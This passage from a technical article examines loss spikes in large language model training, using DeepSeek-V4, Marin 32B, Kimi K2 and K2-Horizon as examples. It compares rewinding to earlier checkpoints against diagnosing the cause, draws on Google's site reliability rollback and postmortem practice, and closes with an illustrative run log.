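The set of chosen experts, $R$, depends on the model's weights from $\Delta t$ steps earlier, while the experts' outputs $f_i$ and their mixing weights $w_i$ use the current model. A sudden change in the model's weights can therefore alter what the experts compute, but it can't affect which experts are chosen until $\Delta t$ steps later. To avoid running two models at once, the program loads each batch early, chooses its experts and saves the choices until they are needed.

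Fireworks AI, a company that offers model training, reports in its blog post *What DeepSeek V4 says about training platforms* that Anticipatory Routing adds about 20% to training time while it is active. The program turns it on only after detecting a spike and rolling back, and later returns to normal routing. If the run stays stable afterward, the dangerous period must have been temporary, and an ordinary rewind might be enough whenever the replay happens to avoid the outliers. But DeepSeek always combined the rollback with a change in routing, so its runs don't show how often a rollback alone would have worked.

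Of the explanations here, this one has the most direct support from production runs, because DeepSeek's engineers changed the suspected mechanism in the large models themselves. They don't report a second full run without the measures, so this was not a controlled test. According to an unsigned online summary of the report, *DeepSeek V4*, they also acknowledge that they lack a complete theory of why the measures work.

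Adam's lagging second-moment estimate can't have directly caused outliers in most of DeepSeek V4's weight matrices, because DeepSeek trained those matrices with Muon, which keeps no such estimate. Routing can't explain the spikes in dense models such as K2-Horizon's 7B model, which had more than 400 on its accepted trajectory.

### Matching the length of a rewind to the cause

For each problem, the table shows how quickly it can develop and the largest models in which researchers or engineers have looked for it. The time scales for attention logits and routing are estimates based on the mechanisms, since none of these sources measured them in a large language model.

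| Cause | Time to develop | Likely effect of a short rewind | Evidence from large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging second-moment estimate | Tens of steps at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, hundreds or more at 0.999 | Can be enough if the replay differs | Seen in runs of up to 546 billion parameters; lowering $\beta_2$ did not save the 104-billion-parameter trials |
| High curvature after Adam's rescaling | The same | Can be enough, but also undoes the spike's own correction | None; measured in models of up to 187 million parameters |
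| Growing attention logits | Probably thousands of steps | Postpones the spike | Normalization used in a 1.6-trillion-parameter run, without a comparison run |
| Drifting output logits | Up to hundreds of thousands of steps | Postpones the spike | Z-loss used in PaLM; precision tested only in small models |
| Outliers and routing | Probably a few steps to hundreds | Can be enough, especially with different routing | Remedies used in both DeepSeek-V4 runs, without a comparison run |

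The repeated spikes near step 199,500 of the large K2-Horizon run fit a combination of fast and slow causes. A slow drift alone can't easily explain why the run passed that point after a rollback of 3,500 steps, less than 2% of the training up to then, so something that developed within those steps must have contributed. A lagging second-moment estimate is one candidate. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the estimate in a checkpoint 38 steps before the spike could be at most seven times higher than at the spike, so it may already have been too low at the checkpoint.

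A fast cause doesn't explain why the next spike came only about 320 steps later. If slow growth somewhere in the network had made the model fragile, many different batches or small changes in the gradients could have set off a spike. Each rollback would then have removed one trigger but left the model fragile. Researchers could check this by loading the published checkpoints from steps 196,000 and 199,500 and comparing their attention logits, output logits and expert activations with those from much earlier in the run.

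## When to stop rewinding and change the run

A rewind restores the model's earlier weights but leaves its design and training recipe unchanged. If either makes the run unstable, the spikes are likely to return, and at some point changing the run takes less compute than rewinding it again. Marin's engineers made such a change partway through a run in 2025, and DeepSeek's engineers included a temporary change in their rollback procedure.

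### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin trained a larger model using the recipe of its 8-billion-parameter model and a design like that of Meta's Llama 3. For about 70,000 steps, the loss spiked more often than in the smaller run or in a trial with 70 billion parameters, but it recovered quickly. When the team published the loss curve, some readers said the run was doomed and others found the spikes acceptable. The engineers continued the run because the spikes did not change the loss's overall trend and the model was far ahead of the 8-billion-parameter one for the same amount of compute.

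They still tried to calm the run. The gradient norm was usually about 0.2, and much larger values often came before a spike, so at step 56,400 they lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2. The spikes continued. The engineers also noticed that unusually large updates always came before the large gradients. A low second-moment estimate could produce this order. From about step 72,200, the program scaled down any update $\Delta_t$ for which

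$$\|\Delta_t\| > \mu_{128} + 2\sigma_{128}$$

where $\mu_{128}$ and $\sigma_{128}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the update norm over a rolling window of 128 steps. Another rule, modelled on one from the OLMo project, skipped an update entirely if its norm was too far above the recent average. If the norms followed a bell curve, about one ordinary step in 44 would exceed this limit.

These measures may have made the spikes less severe, but they did not stop them. Such a limit can miss slow growth because it rises with the updates. Updates that grow by 1% every 128 steps never look unusual, yet they more than double in 10,000 steps. The engineers also accidentally turned off update clipping from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which they think may have contributed to the worse instability that followed.

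The small jump described in the first section came next, and the loss then stayed on a higher plateau. Marin's engineers tried skipping the step where the jump happened, but that didn't help. Rebuilding the optimizer state, as described earlier, helped only briefly. They also replaced AdamW with Muon. The loss looked better at first, partly because some of the learning rates were still warming up, but it still spiked, slightly later than before, and eventually kept rising. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) notes that growing attention logits are more of a concern with Muon than with AdamW, so the new optimizer may have made the underlying problem worse.

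Finally, the engineers added query-key normalization, which limits those logits. They loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, which has this normalization but otherwise matched theirs. They kept the optimizer state and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss rose once, then came back down within about 6.5 billion tokens according to the account written during the run, or about 10 billion according to the later retrospective. At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is about 190 to 300 steps, which falls within the warmup, when a low learning rate makes the loss look better than it otherwise would. After the warmup, the loss settled slightly below its previous curve and did not spike again in the 80,000 steps before the final stage of training.

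BigScience's engineers had added their embedding layer norm only at the start of a run, but Marin's model adapted to a new normalization added partway through. Restarting would have discarded 2.7 trillion tokens of training, 42% of the finished model's total.

The remedy worked although nobody had found what triggered the bad spike. The trigger could have been a particular batch, the missing update clipping, or slow growth that crossed a limit. Query-key normalization may have made the model robust to all three. Marin's engineers concluded that the instability came from the attention layers, not the optimizer state, because only the change to attention lasted. The new warmup is a weaker explanation because it ended after 1,000 steps. Drifting output logits are also unlikely to be the cause, since the run had used z-loss from the beginning.

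The engineers had considered query-key normalization before the run but left it out because their 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models had been stable without it. Those models were therefore a poor guide to what the 32-billion-parameter run needed. Adding the normalization late doesn't seem to have ruined the model. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that it beat OLMo 2 32B, previously the best fully open base model, on 32 of 42 tests. Nobody knows how much better the model could have been with the normalization from the start, because there was no second run to compare.

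### DeepSeek-V4's rollbacks with a change of routing

DeepSeek's engineers first tried rollbacks with no other change. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that these restored the run only temporarily, because they didn't stop the spikes from coming back. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate of a plain rollback is unknown.

They therefore had the program respond to each spike with a short rollback and a period of Anticipatory Routing, the method from the previous section in which older weights choose the experts. Steps in this mode take about 20% longer, so 1,000 of them add as much time as 200 ordinary steps, which is less than a single rollback of 250 steps adds. The larger V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so its run took at least about 350,000 steps. Even if the mode had been on for 5% of them, it would have lengthened the run by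 only about 1%. DeepSeek describes the total overhead as negligible.

DeepSeek kept the limits on the experts' activations in place throughout both V4 runs. If spikes still triggered the change of routing, the limits alone were not enough to prevent them, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many spikes occurred or how much each measure contributed.

The engineers say they do not yet fully understand the theory behind the two measures. They do not know why choosing experts with older weights stabilizes training, so another team would have to find by trial and error how old the weights should be and how long to keep the mode on. But DeepSeek's procedure, like Marin's change, shows that a team can find a lasting remedy without explaining the original spikes, if it knows roughly which part of the model is involved.

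### The case for preventing spikes

BigScience made its changes before training BLOOM, and several later teams also focused mainly on preventing spikes. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens without a rollback or an "irrecoverable" loss spike. There may still have been spikes from which the loss recovered.

Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, make the stronger claim of no spikes at all for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. They credit an optimizer called MuonClip, which combines Muon with a limit on the attention logits. Kimi's post about the model explains that after every step, the program finds the largest logit and computes

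$$\eta = \min\!\left(\frac{t}{\max_{i,j}\, q_i^\top k_j},\; 1\right)$$

where $t$ is a fixed threshold. It then multiplies the weights that produce the queries by $\eta^{\alpha}$ and those that produce the keys by $\eta^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ divides the correction between them. If the threshold is 100 and the largest logit is 400, $\eta$ is 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the program halves both sets of weights, which brings that logit down to 100. Unlike query-key normalization, this adds no weights to the model and does nothing while the logits are small, so a team could probably introduce it during a rewind with less disruption.

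Sirovatka and colleagues also report no spikes in any of the three Trinity models, the largest of which has 400 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens. They gave stability a high priority because they had little time and compute, and chose query-key normalization and gated attention partly for that reason. However, their first attempts at the largest model had trouble with the router. The standard method of balancing the experts adds a small bias to each expert's routing score and moves it up or down by the same fixed amount at every step, so it can never settle. The team instead made the correction depend on the imbalance:

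$$\Delta b_i = \lambda\tanh(\kappa v_i), \qquad v_i = \frac{\bar n - n_i}{\bar n}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $\bar n$ is the average over all experts. With the team's settings, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and $\kappa = 2$, an expert with three times the average number of tokens gets a correction of about $-0.0005$, while one with 1% more than average gets only $-0.00001$. The program also centres the corrections and smooths them over time. This was one of several measures the team took to stabilize the run, so its separate effect is unknown.

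A fourth case, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), concerns a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters per token. Its loss spiked only once during the run. The team monitored the optimizer and the individual experts in detail and used these measurements to choose its remedies.

These runs show that a very large model can finish training without repeated rewinds. They are weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because no team trained a full-size copy without it. The teams also define spikes differently. The K2 Team's z-score can flag a rise in loss too small to see on a plot of the whole run, so a team that judges by eye will report fewer spikes.

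Prevention also costs money that published figures usually leave out. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, but that excludes earlier research and trial runs to test the design. Marin's experience shows that a team can run trials and still leave out the preventive measure it will need.

### The case for tolerating spikes

Many spikes do no measurable harm, as *BioMatrix* found by leaving its own alone. In *COPUS* (2026), a study of changing the batch size during training, every spike passed within a few steps. Most of the visible ones came just after an increase in batch size, when the program also raised the learning rate before Adam's second-moment estimate had caught up. Rewinding would only have made the run repeat the same transition.

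Rewinding can also be good enough when spikes do need a response. The K2 Team finished training its largest model with 40 rollbacks, and 154 spikes remain in the finished model's training history. After its later training stages, that model scored 92.5% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. *K2-Horizon* compares it with four open models of similar size, the best of which scored 91.8%. The comparison can't show whether or how much the spikes hurt the model, but they did not prevent a competitive result.

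The main advantage of rewinding without a diagnosis is that the team doesn't have to understand the spike or risk a change that slows learning. An automatic monitor can handle most cases at night. The drawbacks are repeated training, which came to at least 5% of pre-training in the K2 Team's large run, and a finishing date that is hard to predict. If a fault is growing slowly, the team also loses the chance to fix it while most of the run is still ahead.

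Diagnosis is sometimes quick enough to make the choice easy. Kojic and colleagues traced two early spikes in Mellum 2 to sequences with almost no variety and filtered them out. Checking the batches takes almost no time or compute compared with a rollback, so it is worth doing even if the team intends to rewind.

### Signs that rewinding has stopped paying

If several unchanged replays spike at the same step, an older checkpoint is worth trying. If new spikes appear a little later, as they did in the K2-Horizon run, the model or recipe may have a fault that rollbacks don't fix.

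If the loss settles above its old level after a spike, one rewind is still reasonable because it restores the lower loss. If the loss settles at the same higher level after the replay, Marin's case is a reason to change the run. Engineers should first check the loss on held-out text to rule out a change in the data.

**Rising frequency.** A high rate of rollbacks can be affordable if it stays constant, but a rising rate makes every forecast of the cost too low. Suppose a run has had nine separate rollbacks in 60,000 steps, five of them in the last 10,000. If they fell at random, each would have a one-in-six chance of landing in that last stretch, and the probability of five or more would be

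$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\left(\tfrac16\right)^k\left(\tfrac56\right)^{9-k} \approx 0.009$$

or about one in 110. Repeated attempts at the same spike should count once in this calculation, because otherwise a single bad checkpoint could look like a trend.

### A break-even between rewinding and diagnosis

Suppose a team can either keep rewinding or stop the whole cluster for $D$ hours to look for the cause. Let $q$ be the probability that it finds a remedy that ends the spikes, $N$ the number of further rollbacks it would otherwise need, $C$ the hours lost in each, and $K$ the hours lost in adopting the remedy. On average, the pause saves time if

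$$D < q\,(N C - K)$$

As an illustration, a hypothetical run uses 2,048 GPUs at the speed reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. With K2-Horizon's batches of 33.6 million tokens, each step takes about 10.6 seconds. In this example, each rollback discards 500 steps and relaunching takes half an hour, so $C$ is about 2 hours. The remedy sets the run back 1 hour, roughly the time for the 300 steps in which Marin's loss recovered, and 100,000 steps remain, or about 12 days. The first rate in the table is from the second phase of the large K2-Horizon run, the second is from its first phase, and the third is invented.

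| Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Hours lost to further rollbacks | Longest worthwhile pause if $q$ = 20% | Longest worthwhile pause if $q$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 9 | 1.6 hours | 4 hours |
| 13.8 | 28 | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| 100 | 200 | 40 hours | 100 hours |

At the lowest rollback rate, only a very short investigation would save more time than it takes, which helps explain why teams so often rewind and move on. The remaining length of the run matters just as much. At 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps and with $q$ at 50%, the limit on investigation time drops from 13 hours to less than one when only 10,000 steps remain.

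The formula includes only time. It leaves out engineers' work, any lasting damage from spikes, and what a team learns for its next model, all of which favour diagnosis. It also leaves out the chance that a fix makes the model worse, which favours rewinding.

A team can often avoid a full pause. An eighth of the cluster could replay about 1,000 steps in a day, if the model fits on that many GPUs, and this would use the same GPU time as stopping the whole cluster for three hours. A team can also try a standard remedy without a diagnosis, as Marin did. A 1,000-step trial on the whole cluster takes about 3 hours, so at the middle rate it is worth trying even with a 20% chance of success. When a run is stuck, as K2-Horizon's was near step 200,520, a full pause loses almost no progress.

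## Recording and reviewing a rewind, compared with software practice

Engineers who run large online services also have to choose between restoring a system and explaining its failure. According to their published guides, Google's site reliability engineers restore the service first, but they also save evidence and write a review afterwards. Published accounts of training runs seldom include such a review of each rewind.

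### Restoring, preserving and reviewing

*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's rule that engineers who find or reasonably suspect an error in a new release should restore the previous version before investigating. The alternative is to "roll forward" by releasing a quick patch on top of the faulty version. Hilton advises against this in most cases, because people make mistakes under pressure and each hasty patch takes the service further from the last version known to be good.

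*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, gives similar advice for any major outage. Engineers should first make the service work as well as it can, for example by diverting traffic away from broken machines. They should also save logs and other evidence so they can look for the cause later.

After an incident, software engineers write a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines this as a written record of the incident, its impact, the engineers' response, the root causes and the steps that should prevent a recurrence. In its incident management guide, Google tells engineers to start writing immediately after they resolve the incident and to look beyond the immediate problem. Google's *Incident Response* recommends keeping a working record during the incident, which makes the postmortem easier to write.

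Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage in which reverting a change before diagnosing the problem worked well. One Friday, an engineer pushed a configuration change to the whole company, and nearly all of its public services began crashing and restarting repeatedly. The engineer noticed colleagues' complaints and reversed the change within five minutes, without knowing how far the outage extended. Services began to recover, although some took up to an hour. The review traced the crashes to a rare keyword that an earlier small-scale trial had not used.

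### Whether a training run meets the same conditions

The engineer had a known good version to return to and a recent change to suspect. Restoring the old configuration brought back most of the service, and the recovery was visible within minutes. A training run meets some of these conditions much better than it meets others.

When engineers roll back software, the earlier release has usually served real users for some time. A checkpoint has no such record, because the run has continued from it only once and that continuation ended in a spike. The monitor in *K2-V2* takes the last checkpoint before the spike without checking the model's condition.

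A recent change is also harder to find in a training run. According to Google Cloud, changes cause most problems in production systems, so undoing the latest one is a good first guess. A training run, however, can go for weeks with the same code and settings. Its weights and data batch change at every step, but there is no single release to undo. Engineers should still check for a change, since there is sometimes one to suspect, such as Marin's accidental removal of update clipping.

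Software can also fail without a recent change. Google describes an application whose response times rose nearly tenfold while its processor use almost quadrupled. The problem began days after the last update to the service and affected no other application. With no release to revert, the engineers had to investigate. A training team is in much the same position when the loss spikes in an unchanged run.

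The first sign of recovery can come quickly in training too. At 10.6 seconds per step, as in the break-even example, a replay gets from step 1,000 to step 1,140 in about 25 minutes. But a replay that passes the old spike may still contain the fault. The K2-Horizon run spiked again about 320 steps later. Hilton describes a similar problem in software, where a new release may fail only for users with an apostrophe in their names. Engineers may not notice until most servers run the new version, so Hilton suggests tracking errors separately for each version. A training team has no second copy of the run to compare with unless it pays for one.

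Training compares best with software practice in restoring an earlier state. In another incident that Google describes, a bug in a shutdown program caused disks to be wiped on machines around the world. Reversing the command could not recover the data, and engineers needed three days to restore most of the capacity. By contrast, a full training checkpoint holds everything the next step depends on, and customers have not added anything to the run since it was saved, so a rewind can restore the run exactly, apart from differences in hardware and rounding.

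Rewinding is more complicated when the model's design has changed since the checkpoint was saved. When Marin's engineers added query-key normalization at step 80,000, later checkpoints no longer matched the old architecture. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would have required the old code or a repeat of the conversion. Software teams have the same difficulty when a release changes the structure of a database. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that can handle the new structure but has no new features, then changing the database, and finally adding the features. Engineers can then remove the features without undoing the database change.

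Teams also need to test rollbacks before an emergency. Google once blocked access to a single test database to find hidden dependencies, and important systems failed within minutes. The engineers could not reverse the change because they had never tested the procedure, and restoring access by another method took up to an hour. A training team can run a small test of its procedure by loading a checkpoint on spare machines, repeating ten steps and comparing the losses with the log. A difference much larger than rounding error would suggest that the program had failed to restore something, such as the optimizer state.

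The reason for acting quickly also differs. During an outage, users see errors until someone restores the service. A stopped training run wastes processor time, but nobody depends on the unfinished model, and the evidence doesn't change while the run is idle. A team can therefore take a few minutes to save evidence, even if a full investigation would waste too much processor time.

### A model log entry

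Public logs of large runs are rare. ML Engineering listed only six in February 2024, including OPT-175B's logbook. The table shows a possible log entry for the run from the first section, whose loss spikes at step 1,140. Its measurements and outcomes are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Spike | Loss rose from 2.6 to 7.9 at step 1,140; engineer stopped the run there |
| Checkpoints available | Steps 500, 750 and 1,000 |
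| Data range | Batches 1,001 to 1,140, with file names and positions |
| Signals | Gradient norm rose from step 1,136; held-out loss was normal at step 1,000 |
| Recent changes | Two new machines at step 870; no change to code, data or settings |
| Hypotheses | Faulty machine: no spike on other machines. Harmful batch: no spike with other data. Unstable state: spike with any data |
| Replay 1 | From step 1,000, no change: spike at step 1,141 |
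| Replay 2 | From step 1,000, different machines of the same type: spike at step 1,140 |
| Replay 3 | From step 1,000, other data in place of batches 1,121 to 1,140: spike at step 1,143 |
| Replay 4 | From step 500, original data and machines: no spike by step 1,600; team accepted this branch |
| Evidence kept | Full checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 1,140, and the logs of all replays |
| Conclusion | State at step 1,000 probably unstable; reason unknown; second review at step 5,000 |

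The engineers should write down each hypothesis's prediction before the replay, because otherwise they can easily find an explanation to fit whatever happens. Google likewise recommends tests whose results will rule out one set of explanations or another. In this example, replay 2 makes a faulty machine unlikely, and replay 3 shows that the replaced batches were not necessary for the spike. An entry that recorded only the successful replay would omit both findings, and another engineer might repeat the tests a month later.

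The conclusion leaves the cause open, which is acceptable in a review. Google acknowledges that engineers can often identify only probable causes in a production system, because several factors may act together and the failure may occur only when the system is in a particular state. The engineers review the run a second time because a smooth replay is only weak evidence of lasting recovery. If new spikes have appeared by step 5,000, they can connect them to this entry instead of treating each as a separate event.

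The training program can fill in most of the table, but engineers would need to add the hypotheses and the conclusion. In *K2-V2*, the monitor backed up relevant checkpoints and notified the engineers of the spike and the recovery action.

Keeping the checkpoints is the expensive part. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has about 379 billion weights, counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. If the program saves each weight and both of Adam's averages as 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint takes

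$$379\text{ billion} \times 3 \times 4\text{ bytes} \approx 4.5\text{ terabytes}$$

Two checkpoints for each of that run's 40 rollbacks would take about 364 terabytes. For comparison, the team that trained K2-65B had 411 terabytes of disk space in total. Keeping both checkpoints only for spikes that come back after a replay, and deleting them after the second review, would take less space. In a fully deterministic run, the earlier checkpoint and the data positions are enough, because engineers can recreate the spike from them. In other runs, they may never reproduce the same branch.

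### LLM360's preserved spikes

LLM360 kept and published much more evidence than most teams. *LLM360 K2* lists training logs, incident records and the exact data sequence among the materials released for K2-65B, the first K2 model. LLM360 also published the pairs of spiked and normal checkpoints mentioned earlier.

Researchers can use these pairs to look for a cause after the run has ended. They could load the spiked and normal versions of checkpoint 170, for example, and compare the attention logits, the output logits and the size of the weights in each layer. A large difference in only a few layers would suggest local damage, while a shift in all the output logits would fit the drift described earlier. But the spike could have caused the difference rather than resulted from it, so researchers would also have to examine checkpoints from before the first spike.

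The checkpoints LLM360 released for K2 are too far apart to show how its first loss spike began. *LLM360 K2* gives a batch size of 2,040 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. The team saved a checkpoint every 3.9 billion tokens, or about every 930 steps, and LLM360 lists every second checkpoint from 160 to 178 for the start of the spike. The listed checkpoints are therefore about 1,860 steps apart, but a spike can begin and peak within a few steps.

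Repeating the steps between checkpoints would require the optimizer state, which the published files probably lack. The report gives the size of each checkpoint as over 100 gigabytes. The 65 billion weights alone take 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and Adam's averages would add another 520 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Researchers could still restart from the weights, but rebuilding the averages from scratch might prevent the original spike or cause a different one.

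The records are also inconsistent about how long the team let the spikes run. *LLM360 K2* says the team continued for "a few steps" after each one, but LLM360 gives the first spike's length as about 34 checkpoints, or roughly 31,600 steps. The second figure is more plausible, since a few steps would not have produced a long series of checkpoints. A branch that long can also show whether the model began to recover. A log entry with the first and last step of each branch would have avoided the confusion.

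### What a curve of the accepted trajectory leaves out

Most readers learn about a run's stability from its published loss curve. The curve in *K2-V2* leaves out every stretch of training that a restart erased, while the histogram next to it includes spikes from those stretches. A reader who looks only at the curve would underestimate how often the run failed. The same would be true of the large K2-Horizon run, where most of the first phase's spikes were in erased stretches.

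*K2-Horizon* reports that the run reached step 199,538 at least twelve times, and that five of those attempts spiked there or within a few steps. A curve of the accepted trajectory would show only one pass through this step, without a spike.

Such a curve also understates the compute the run used, because it shows each step only once. It can make comparisons between teams misleading, too. Suppose two teams train equally unstable models, and one rewinds after ten bad steps while the other waits for the loss to recover. The first team's curve will look smoother, and readers may attribute the difference to its optimizer or data instead of its rewinding policy.

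To avoid this, a team can plot the loss against all the steps it executed, including the discarded ones, and mark each rewind and each change of settings. *K2-Horizon* comes close with a plot that shows spikes on the accepted trajectory in blue, spikes on erased branches in red, and rollbacks as triangles. Another of its plots has a separate row for every attempt to get past the difficult stretch near step 199,500. Google's engineers similarly mark the start and end of each deployment on a graph of error rates.

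### Faults that the loss does not show

Even a complete loss curve doesn't show faults that barely affect the loss. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, for example, temporarily dropped about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GSM8K without a loss spike. The largest model's scores on BBH, a test of reasoning, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, also fell sharply in its last training stage and recovered by the next checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* reports no noticeable change in the training loss during these drops.

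The K2 Team does not explain the drops. The models may have lost some ability for a time, or only changed the format of their answers. In either case, the loss can stay almost the same because it is an average over all tokens. If the loss on a fraction $f$ of the tokens rises by $\delta$, the average rises by

$$\Delta L = f\delta$$

If the loss rises by 5 on one token in a thousand, the average loss rises by only 0.005, less than half the usual fluctuation of 0.012 in the largest model's first phase. But each affected token becomes about 150 times less likely. If every answer in a benchmark depends on such a token, the score could collapse.

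Averaging the loss over 1,000 steps would reduce random fluctuation to about 0.0004, so a lasting rise of 0.005 could be visible. This works only if the affected kind of token is common enough in the training data. A team could also track the loss on a small fixed set of worked solutions, which takes far less computation than having the model write full answers.

A monitor that tracks only training loss can't trigger a rewind for such a fault or confirm that a rewind has removed it. Benchmarks can do both, but slowly. If a team evaluates the largest model every 5,000 steps, a fault that starts just after one evaluation goes unnoticed until the next. Returning to the last checkpoint with good scores then discards 168 billion tokens of training, more than the deepest rollback in that run. The team must then retrain for 5,000 steps to get back to the point where the scores were low.

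Even then, a good score would not prove that the rewind helped. The K2 Team let its 3.7-billion-parameter model continue training after the drop, and the model recovered. If the team had rewound it instead, the scores would probably have been normal at the next evaluation, and the engineers could have credited the rewind without knowing that the model would have recovered anyway.

Neither Google's guides nor the K2 reports extend this argument to AI systems in use or to research that AI systems carry out, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a company updates a model that checks contracts, and the new version misses a rare but important kind of clause. The model still answers quickly and produces no error messages, so nothing prompts the company to revert. If a lawyer finds the fault by chance and the company restores the old version, the company's usual measurements look the same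 before and after. Only a test with that kind of clause can confirm the repair, and the engineers must already know what was wrong to write one. Reverting first may still be a sensible precaution if the old version has a better record, but the company can't know it worked until someone has at least partly diagnosed the fault.

Errors in research are also difficult to undo because later work builds on earlier results. Suppose an AI system runs 200 experiments, and an error enters its analysis program at the fortieth. The results look plausible, and the system uses them to choose the remaining experiments. Restoring the old program corrects future calculations but not the conclusions already drawn or the decisions that people based on them. To find the affected work, the researchers would need a record of the program version and data behind each result.

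Researchers could also look for errors before any appear in the results. Google recommends running test data with a known correct output through a system to locate a fault. Researchers could do the same routinely by mixing problems with known answers into an AI system's work. This would take some computing time and detect only the kinds of error the problems cover, but they could reuse the problems after a rollback to check whether those errors were gone.
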